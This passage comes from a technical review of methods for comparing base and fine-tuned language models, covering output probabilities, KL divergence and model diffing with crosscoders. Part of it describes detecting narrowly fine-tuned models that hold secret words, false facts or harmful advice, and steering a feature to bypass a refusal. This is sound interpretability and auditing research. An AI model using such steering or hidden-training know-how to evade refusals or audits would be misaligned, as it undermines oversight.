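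The scores can also represent one-way relations, which an ordinary distance can't. To find which of two sentences entails the other, Liu and colleagues take the lower of the two scores for each continuation and check which sentence's scores are closer to these minimums. This identified the direction more often than chance or a comparison of likelihoods did. A similar test did better than chance at telling which of two words, such as "animal" and "dog", was more general.

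Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, because those intentions lie outside the text. Liu and colleagues respond that their own definition concerns meaning from the model's perspective and matches human judgements fairly well. This is evidence that continuations carry a lot of information about meaning, but it can't settle whether meaning consists in them, because Bender and Koller could accept every result and still hold that something is missing.

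Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could compare models that share a vocabulary, as most base models and their fine-tuned versions do. One could give both models the same prompt and compare how they score the same continuations. But this would also compare probabilities over words, so the models that answered "It's Paris." and "The capital of France is Paris." would again look very different.

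A more promising approach might be to compare distances within each model, as Picozzi did with next-token predictions, and check whether both models treat the same pairs of texts as having the same meaning. Differences in style between the models would then matter less.

### The dispute over state-space semantics

In the 1990s, philosophers were already debating how to compare meanings across different systems. They asked how two people can share a concept when their brains differ in many details.

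In Paul Churchland's theory of state-space semantics, a brain represents something by a pattern of activity across many neurons. This pattern is a point in a space where each neuron's activity is one coordinate, and its content depends on where the point lies in relation to others. The point for orange, for example, lies between the points for red and yellow. A concept corresponds to a prototype, a typical point with similar cases around it.

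Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this doesn't explain how two people's concepts can be the same. No two brains have the same neurons and connections, so a position in one can't be looked up in the other. We could match the dimensions by what they stand for, such as brightness, but that assumes the two brains share some contents, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Saying that concepts need only be similar doesn't help either, because similarity in this theory means closeness, and two points can only be close if they are in the same space.

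Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell replied in 2000 with a method that doesn't require a common space. They gave two artificial neural networks the same inputs, measured the distances between the resulting patterns within each network, and calculated how strongly the two sets of distances correlated. The table shows a made-up example with networks of two and three neurons.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
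|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | (5, 5, 5) |
| Wolf | (0, 1) | (5, 5, 7) |
| Car | (3, 0) | (11, 5, 5) |
| Distance from dog to wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from dog to car | 3 | 6 |
| Distance from wolf to car | 3.16 | 6.32 |

If every distance between points in one network is twice the corresponding distance in another, the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though we can't subtract a point in one network from a point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell found that networks trained on the same classification task developed similar patterns of distances, even when they had different numbers of hidden units and their inputs were encoded differently. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) relies on the same idea.

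This answers the objection about dimensions well, because it gives a clear sense in which two different networks can be similar. However, Fodor and Lepore had also raised what they called the collateral information problem. As *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* describes it, the problem arises because people may have entirely different histories. A shepherd and someone who was once bitten presumably share the concept of a dog, but they associate dogs with different things, so the distances from "dog" to other concepts will differ.

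If every association contributes to a concept's content, hardly any two people share a concept, but if only some do, the theory needs a principle for choosing them. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation measures how closely two sets of distances match overall, so a lower score could reflect either a different concept or different beliefs about the same thing. Churchland could accept that shared meaning comes in degrees, and would then expect a lower correlation for the shepherd and the bitten person. Fodor and Lepore would probably see this as giving up the idea that the two can disagree about the same thing.

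Townsend (2023) extended the method to test several theories in which a network represents things through the relations among its internal states. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues studied a closely related technique that neuroscientists use to compare brains with artificial networks, and warned that it can lead to false conclusions about how the systems work. Two systems can have similar patterns of distances even though they respond to different features of what they see. For example, if the animals in a set of pictures share a texture, one system might respond to the animals and the other to the texture.

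## How fine-tuning changes a model's output probabilities

A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's vocabulary, so researchers can see what training changed by comparing the two models' probabilities token by token, without a judge or an encoder.

### The token-shift procedure

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, proposed a simple way to do this:

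1. Give the fine-tuned model a question and let it write an answer by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, give the base model the question and the answer so far.
3. Look up how the base model ranks the token that the fine-tuned model wrote next.

They called a position in the fine-tuned model's answer unshifted if the base model ranked the token there first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted otherwise. Under greedy decoding, every token in the answer is the fine-tuned model's top choice, so every marginal or shifted position is a flip, meaning that the two models have different top choices there.

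On 1,000 questions, an average of 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three predictions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". Words that carried information were mostly unshifted, such as "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length in an answer about a dog breed. The two models' predictions also grew more similar as answers went on.

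A flip rate of 22.3% is small by some standards but much higher than the rate in *Chinese Decision*, where 8-bit copies changed about 1% of their originals' top choices. Flip counts also leave out changes in probability that don't affect the ranking.

### The claim that alignment training is superficial

Earlier in 2023, Zhou and colleagues had proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training (here, teaching a model to act as a helpful and safe assistant) mainly teaches it which formats to use. Their evidence was that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a base model into a good assistant.

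Lin and colleagues took the token shifts as direct support for this. They also showed that, given a fixed prompt with three example answers, base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B performed about as well as their fine-tuned versions, or better. The fine-tuned versions were chat models from before developers commonly trained models to reason at length.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, used the same kind of test to compare a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to a base model and an instruction-tuned model, each with 1.5 billion. The reasoning model's flip rate fell to about 0.2 early in the answer, then rose and stayed around 0.3. The flip rate between the instruction-tuned model and the base model fell and stayed low. They concluded that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

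The difference in size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data agreed closely with the large one throughout. Many of the flips were words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of a sentence. "Wait" can begin a check that changes the final answer, even though such words look stylistic.

Other researchers tested the hypothesis by measuring how much training the improvement needs. According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. In the paper's own experiments on a small Olmo 2 model, a little supervised training taught the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

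*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a base model can gain by retraining only its output layer. Retraining that layer was enough to make models safer and less toxic, but a gap remained on mathematics problems and on questions that invite common misconceptions.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) object that "superficial" need not refer only to the output layer. They instead use the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the base model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or small changes to the weights. Nobody can compute this shortest length, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit.

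A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to reach 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without help, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%. The best scores reached from the base models required far longer programs, up to about 6 gigabytes for SmolLM3. After the developers' own fine-tuning, programs longer than about a kilobyte improved scores little further. That fine-tuning included training data for the same tasks, which may explain part of the effect.

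This is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what these tasks require, but it doesn't measure how much behaviour changes. The instruction "Answer in French." takes only 17 bytes but would change almost every token of an answer. Laubrock found partial support for the hypothesis, but fine-tuning also affected the quality of the models' judgements, not just their format.

### Where reinforcement learning changes the probabilities

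In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison, using whole next-token distributions instead of ranks. They studied Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. One was trained with DAPO, which allows larger increases in a token's probability and has no penalty for moving away from the base model. The other, SimpleRL, was more tightly constrained. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the base model scored 8.2%, SimpleRL 25.5% and DAPO 44.8%.

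Each trained model wrote 32 responses per problem, and the researchers then measured its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model at every position. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly at the end.

Some of these near-zero values come from how the researchers measured divergence. Before comparing two distributions, they kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.71 and the other gives it 0.99, both shortened distributions contain only that token, so the divergence is exactly zero. If the vocabulary had only one other token, the divergence between the full distributions would be 0.09 nats. However, they found a similar pattern when they used estimates of the full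 distributions.

A divergence above 0.1 nats counted as high. Below that, the base model was usually confident. SimpleRL's high-divergence positions were mostly ones where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO also changed some confident predictions. Even at high-divergence positions, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens there had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Training therefore mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

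Chat models also differ from their base models more often where the base model is uncertain. In *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), Llama-2-70B and its chat version disagreed on more than 90% of tokens when the base model's highest token probability was below 0.1. That probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but those positions included more than 80% of the disagreements.

This pattern depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) repeated the measurement on 30 mathematics problems that the base model usually failed. Models trained with GRPO, a standard method, stayed close to the base model at most positions. A variant called RLRT, designed to encourage exploration, produced far more positions where the divergence was high.

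### Swapping tokens between models

Meng and colleagues tested whether these few positions matter by letting one model write a response but taking the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table shows the results on AIME 2024. The swap counts are averages per response and exclude swaps that inserted the same token.

| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
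|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's raised its accuracy to SimpleRL's level, and replacing 5% of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's removed SimpleRL's advantage. The inserted base-model tokens were mostly reasonable in context, but they led to more wrong answers.

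This is partly expected, because a mixture that follows the second model wherever the two clearly differ should resemble that model. But the remaining small differences could have added up. Meng and colleagues prove that, if the threshold applies to KL, the whole-text KL between the mixture and the second model is at most the threshold times the average number of unswapped positions. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 950 such positions, the limit is 28.5 nats, which guarantees almost nothing about how closely the mixture matches the second model. In the experiment, however, the remaining differences had little effect on accuracy.

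They also limited the number of swaps and had the main model finish the response alone once it reached the limit. Accuracy changed gradually as the limit rose, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. So the gains came from many decisions spread through the response, some of which influenced text that the other model generated later.

### Why a few changed tokens can change a whole answer

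Fei and colleagues give an example of this. They asked Llama-2-70B, a base model, how many students didn't make the team if 39 girls and 4 boys tried out and 26 got called back. It immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. They then let a smaller chat model supply a word whenever the base model was uncertain. The chat model contributed openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", after which the base model worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17.

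Across 11 benchmarks, this method raised Llama-2-70B's average score from 33.8% to 57.9%, slightly above the chat version's 56.7%, although it affected only about 10% of the tokens. The non-mathematical phrase "So, let's" determined whether the model did any mathematics.

Teacher forcing hides this effect because it puts the fine-tuned model's earlier choices into the base model's input. Suppose a base model answers a question half the time and otherwise continues with more questions, while its fine-tuned version answers 99% of the time. Suppose the first token determines which happens, and both models give the same probabilities once an answer has begun. If the fine-tuned model writes a 100-token answer, the comparison finds a difference only at the first token, even though a user would see the base model fail to answer half the time.

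The same reasoning applies to Lin and colleagues' finding that shifts become rarer later in an answer. They note that their base model could write a fluent answer after the words "Thank you for asking! The". The base model's agreement with the fine-tuned model later in an answer shows that it can continue such an answer, but is little evidence of how often it would begin one.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

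Supervised fine-tuning, such as instruction tuning, trains a model on responses supplied by someone else, whereas reinforcement learning rewards responses the model generates itself. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics questions. They used correct solutions written by a larger model for supervised fine-tuning and rewarded correct final answers for reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for the supervised version trained on the larger model's answers without extended reasoning.

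| | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL between base and fine-tuned model, mathematics | – | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL between base and fine-tuned model, following instructions | – | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average change in token rank | – | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, mathematics | 60.4% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy, following instructions | 69.2% | 41.4% | 70.0% |

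The model trained by reinforcement learning changed less than the one trained by supervised fine-tuning but improved more. On instruction following, which neither model was trained on, supervised fine-tuning produced about 15 times as much KL divergence as reinforcement learning and greatly reduced accuracy.

Huan and colleagues also counted the tokens whose rank changed in individual responses. For one mathematics question, a supervised model had 390 and the reinforcement learning model had 15. For a request to write a resignation email, the counts were 158 and 14. These counts aren't adjusted for response length, so part of the gap may come from longer responses. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which have little use in writing a short email.

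Meng and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning changed the output probabilities at many more positions than DAPO did, and raised the probability of more tokens that were unlikely under the base model. Both fine-tuned models started from the same base model, but the supervised one was trained on 42,000 examples derived from DeepSeek-R1, so the training data differed as well as the method.

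In both comparisons, the supervised model learned from another model's text, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) isolated the effect of this difference in *RL's Razor*. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B model on science questions in four ways, with or without its own responses and with or without examples of wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own responses reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL, whether or not they used wrong answers.

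Two ways of fine-tuning a model can make it equally accurate but change its output probabilities by different amounts. Suppose a model can give two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and gives wrong answers the rest of the time. If training keeps only the model's own correct answers, the new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Both have doubled, so the KL of the new model from the old is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the model instead learns from a teacher that always writes B, it gives B with probability 1, and the KL is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's own correct answers gives the smallest KL from the original model among distributions that are always correct.

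Supervised fine-tuning can therefore also stay close to the original model if it trains on the right text. In a small image-labelling task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the least KL divergence from the original model. A network trained on those labels by supervised learning forgot less of an earlier task than one trained by reinforcement learning.

They also tested which measures predict this forgetting. In the image task, KL from the original network to the fine-tuned one explained 96% of the variation, total variation explained 80%, and distances between hidden activations explained only 52% to 55%. In language models, KL explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52 in its language models, which corresponds to 27% of the variation in a linear fit. A large KL is probably a useful warning that a model may have lost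 other abilities, but developers still need to test those abilities directly.

### Whose text is scored

Most of these studies score text that the fine-tuned model wrote. This works well for finding where the base model would depart from the fine-tuned model's answers, but it rarely covers behaviour that training removed. If a base model often gives dangerous instructions and its fine-tuned version refuses, the fine-tuned model's text will contain almost no dangerous instructions. The comparison then shows that the two models differ on the first few words of the refusal, but not how the fine-tuned model would continue if a response had already begun giving the instructions.

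The choice can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of a base model that answers only half the time. Suppose the two models differ at every position after a text begins with more questions. The base model begins half of its texts this way, and the fine-tuned model only 1%.

| Who writes the 100-token texts | Average number of positions that differ | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.99 | 2% |
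| Base model | 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5 | 51% |

Someone could correctly report that fine-tuning changed either 2% or 51% of positions, so finding few changes in the fine-tuned model's text is weak evidence that training changed little overall.

KL can be computed in either direction on any text, but the per-token KLs add up, on average, to the KL over whole texts only when the first model in the KL wrote the text. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead averages KL(base‖fine-tuned) over 269 fixed question-and-answer pairs. Kishino and colleagues also used fixed text to get their median of 0.40 bits per byte for fine-tuned models.

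Fixed text is useful for comparing several fine-tuned models because they all receive the same input. To compare one fine-tuned model with its base, it is better to collect both models' answers to the same prompts, score every answer with both models, and report the divergence separately for each model's answers. If the divergence is much larger on the base model's answers, the fine-tuned model has probably stopped producing some kinds of answer that the base model gives.

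## What internal comparison of base and fine-tuned models reveals

Comparing outputs shows which tokens fine-tuning made more or less likely, but not what changed inside the model. To find that out, researchers run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and compare their internals, a method called model diffing. What they find depends a lot on how they describe the hidden vectors.

### Similar vectors with different features

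In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, each on a different task. The cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' hidden vectors never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra rewrote the same vectors as lists of features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557.

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each hidden vector h as a sum:

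h ≈ b + z(1)d(1) + z(2)d(2) + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is that feature's strength. The autoencoder computes a score for every feature from h, and sets the feature's strength to zero if the score is below its threshold. Training keeps the approximation close while leaving most strengths at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Gemma 3 1B has hidden vectors of 1,152 numbers, and the largest autoencoder in the study had 262,144 features. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training.

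| Training task | Hidden vectors, layer 7 | Hidden vectors, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

A made-up example shows how the two similarities can differ so much. Suppose a hidden vector changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, because the first coordinate dominates both vectors. If b is (10, 0, 0) and two features read the second and third coordinates, the feature strengths change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the similarity between the strengths is zero. Timkey and van Schijndel found dominant coordinates of this kind in older models, so a cosine similarity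 of 0.96 is weak evidence that little has changed.

Thresholds can also exaggerate small changes, since a feature just above its threshold switches off after a tiny movement. Chopra doesn't report how far the feature similarity would fall after a random movement of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning. The two measures also rank the tasks differently. At layer 22, tool-call training moved the hidden vectors slightly more than safety training did but changed the features much less.

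Chopra also found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the hidden vectors, pushed the starting model's vectors one standard deviation along each direction, and counted the features that switched on or off. This count is the Hamming distance between the on/off patterns before and after the push, which Chopra averaged over 500 tokens. In the made-up case, the Hamming distance is 2. The count doesn't compare the starting model with the fine-tuned one, because both patterns come from the starting model.

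These counts of switched features only show how many directions the analysis flagged as unusual at each layer, so they don't support Chopra's inference that safety training mostly affects early layers. The analysis listed the ten most frequently switched features for each flagged direction. It flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which produced the totals of 30 and 10 that Chopra relies on.

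Chopra didn't record next-token probabilities or generated text, so 0.96 and 0.557 are both internal measures, and either could better predict behaviour. The starting model was also Google's instruction-tuned version, so the study can't show what changes when a base model becomes a chat model.

### Features that seemed to belong only to the chat model

An autoencoder trained on one model may describe another model's vectors badly. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one list of features for both models. It computes a single set of strengths for each text, but gives each feature one direction in the base model and another in the chat model:

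base vector ≈ b + z(1)d(1) + z(2)d(2) + …

chat vector ≈ b* + z(1)d*(1) + z(2)d*(2) + …

If training shrinks d(j) to zero, the base model seems not to use feature j. Researchers took such a feature to be one that chat training had added.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, checked this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed to be chat-only, but most were artefacts. Like earlier crosscoders, it was trained with a penalty on the total size of the features' contributions, which causes two problems:

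- Shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 0.4 to the base vector and 1 to the chat vector, and the penalty for a contribution of size s is s. For the base model, the squared error plus the penalty is (0.4 − s)² + s, which is lowest at s = 0, so the base direction disappears. For the chat model it is (1 − s)² + s, which is lowest at s = 0.5, so the chat direction survives.
- Decoupling. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to both vectors. One shared feature incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature for the same concept also incur 2, so training has no reason to prefer the shared one.

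Minder and colleagues exposed these cases with a method they call latent scaling. For each chat-only feature, they found the multiples of its chat contribution that best fit the base model's vectors and the chat model's vectors, then divided the base multiple by the chat multiple. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models contain it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4, even though the crosscoder's base direction is zero.

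They then trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of features active on average and does not penalize their size. Splitting a concept into two separate features is wasteful in this crosscoder because it takes up two of the limited places instead of the one a shared feature would need. Most of its chat-only features passed the test. These features responded to inputs such as false statements by the user, questions about the model's own emotions, and several kinds of harmful request.

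Minder and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding the chat contributions of chosen features to the base model's middle-layer vector and running the result through the chat model's upper layers. They then measured the KL divergence of the resulting predictions from the chat model's normal predictions. Adding all the features reduced the KL by 59% over whole responses and by 78% near the start of a response. The more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features reduced the KL near the start by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%.

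These percentages leave out the effect of fine-tuning on the upper layers. Every run used the chat model's version of those layers, so the gap to be closed reflects only changes to the lower layers.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the control tokens that mark the speakers' turns. Swapping in the chat model's vectors only at those tokens worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. A comparison on plain text, which has no such tokens, could therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

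### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Crosscoders are still biased towards features that the two models share, because one shared feature helps to reconstruct both vectors. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the chat vector minus the base vector, in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. In the same kind of test, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the difference removed 88% of the KL, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. The part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct removed 30%, while the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed 60%, as much as the crosscoder's reconstruction did.

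These figures can add up to more than 100% because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change. If a reconstruction captures half of a difference, the missing half produces only a quarter of the KL, so either half alone removes 75%.

The difference autoencoder explained 82% of the variance in the vectors. If all directions affected the outputs equally, the unexplained 18% would leave roughly 18% of the KL, but only 12% remained. The comparison is rough, but it fits a suggestion by Dumas and colleagues that some of the internal difference is noise that doesn't affect behaviour.

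*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to crosscoders by prioritizing directions that change between the models. On ten narrowly fine-tuned models, the method outperformed others based on sparse autoencoders but only matched one that doesn't use them.

### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can also compare models of different widths, because each model has its own set of directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divided the features in advance into a shared group and one exclusive group for each model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that exist in only one language.

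One comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B used 100 million matched pairs of vectors. One feature exclusive to Qwen concerned views aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused, and amplifying it produced propaganda. Amplifying one of Llama's features made the model assert American superiority. But Llama's ordinary answer was balanced, and suppressing the feature had no notable effect, so this feature may not correspond to a difference that users would see.

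The Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs and the Llama feature in four. In another pair of models, the method found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers hadn't known to look for this feature, and the ability to find such unexpected differences is an advantage over a fixed list of behavioural tests.

However, most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. On simulated data where the truly exclusive concepts were known, reserving groups of features recovered more of them but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and behavioural tests. They also point out that the other model may still represent an exclusive feature's concept in a different way.

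### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

The best evidence that internal comparison is useful comes from models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six had learned to keep a secret word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

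The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts. They took the difference between the two models' middle-layer vectors at each of the first five tokens, and averaged it over the texts. Then they interpreted this average in two ways:

- They inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For one cake-baking model, these included "Culinary".
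- They added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's hidden vectors while the model was writing. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

To test how informative this was, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. Another agent saw only ordinary responses. The agents could also send the models a limited number of prompts. A grader scored their conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad subject.

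| What the agent saw | Prompts allowed | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Internal differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces probably arise because every training document shares a subject, so a model can lower its training loss by always favouring that subject. In three models, the researchers took the part of each hidden vector that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's value. This made predictions worse on the training documents in all three models and better on unrelated text in two.

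Few developers would train a chatbot on such uniform data. After ordinary chat tuning, the same method revealed little or nothing. In a separate experiment on false facts, adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2. The added text also made the false facts harder to learn, especially for a small Llama model, so weaker learning may explain part of the decline.

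### How much of the advantage comes from looking inside

The agent without internal access saw only sampled responses, which contain much less information than the full output probabilities. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) used the models' logits instead. At each position in ordinary web text, they subtracted the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and listed the tokens with the largest increases. They then counted how often each token appeared in these lists.

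On the same benchmark, this method found more relevant tokens than the one based on hidden vectors and led to higher agent scores. It did so at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training documents.

Logits can reveal changes that samples almost never show. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after an unrelated sentence from one in a billion to one in ten million. The KL divergence is below a millionth of a nat in either direction, but the token's logit rises by about 4.6 relative to the others. A consistent rise of this size across thousands of positions would be easy to detect.

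So the agents' results show an advantage over sampled responses, but not over outputs in general. Comparing logits requires access to them, and the method as published also needs both models to use the same tokens. It can't show where in the model a change occurred.

Hidden vectors did slightly better than logits at a different task, grouping fine-tuned models by subject. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 models from each of three base models, across five subjects including law and medicine. They described each model by the change in its final hidden vector after fine-tuning, averaged over five generic prompts such as "Please provide a response".

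The grouping score compares each model's average distance from other models trained on the same subject with its average distance from those in the nearest other subject. If these distances are 2 and 5, the score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The average score was 0.61 for hidden vectors and 0.51 for logits. A version of Liu and colleagues' method, which compares the scores a model gives to sampled continuations, scored 0.20, and sentence embeddings of the models' responses scored only 0.09. Each model was trained on a single subject, so the results may not carry over to broader training.

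### Scaling what fine-tuning added

Steering with a difference shows that a direction can influence what the model writes, but researchers often have to add far more of it than fine-tuning did. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) instead isolates fine-tuning's contribution at every layer and scales it up or down.

They feed the fine-tuned model's current hidden vector x into the same layer of both models. If the base layer adds P and the fine-tuned layer adds P + F, then F is the part due to fine-tuning. Both layers receive the same input, so F doesn't include differences carried up from earlier layers. The tuning contribution at the last token is

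‖ΣF‖ / (‖ΣP‖ + ‖ΣF‖),

where the sums run over all layers and the size of a vector is the sum of its absolute values. If the summed F has size 20 and the summed P has size 80, the contribution is 0.2.

Nuti and colleagues multiplied F by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 and tested the models on questions about beliefs and personality. In Llama 2 13B, a factor of 1.25 increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Across 23 such tests, the factor that most reduced agreement lowered it by an average of 2.8% to 25.2%, depending on the model. The size of F therefore affects behaviour.

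They also prove a bound on the distance between the two models' final hidden vectors. Let β be the largest value that the ratio above reaches at any layer, computed over all the tokens and using the sums up to that layer. The distance is then at most

L × S × (1 + K)^L × β/(1 − β),

where L is the number of layers, S is the largest possible output of a base layer, and K limits how much a change in a layer's input can change its output. If β is zero, the final vectors are identical. But for a model with 32 layers, K = 1 and β = 0.01, the bound is about 1.4 billion times S. Even with K = 0.1 it is 6.8 times S. The bound gives a reason to expect that a small tuning contribution means similar final vectors, but it is too loose to guarantee this for a real model. It also doesn't cover the output probabilities, because fine-tuning may have changed the final matrix too.

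Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a series of example refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the distance between the final vectors fell at first, but the tuning contribution rose. They interpret this as increased internal activity due to fine-tuning, even though the next token no longer changed.

### Measuring internal and output change together

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on mathematics and programming, then tested 15 kinds of behaviour. For each of seven concepts, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence), they also found a direction in the hidden vectors that separates contrasting examples, and measured how fine-tuning changed it. These changes correlated with the changes in behaviour, with coefficients up to 0.95. Supervised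 fine-tuning shifted the behavioural scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.5.

This is good evidence that a well-chosen internal measure can track a particular behaviour, although 0.95 is the highest correlation, not a typical one. The overall distance from the starting model was less informative, because it kept growing throughout supervised fine-tuning even when a behaviour such as sycophancy worsened early and then partly recovered.

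Internal distances also depend on the layer and the text. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CKA changed most in the later layers for every model and task tested. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), models trained on a word-guessing game changed three to five times as much on prompts about the game as on neutral ones.

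A crude output measure can make internal changes seem to have no effect on behaviour. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), the hidden vectors of three models reorganised substantially during fine-tuning, while their refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed around 2% to 3%, no more than noise. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between successive versions' next-token distributions showed that the outputs were also changing.

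*The Internal–Output Decorrelation* makes the stronger claim that internal and output change can be inversely related in large models. Its single author fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on four collections of text, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The author measured internal change with a crosscoder and output change by KL. The table gives the results for the largest size, 70 billion parameters.

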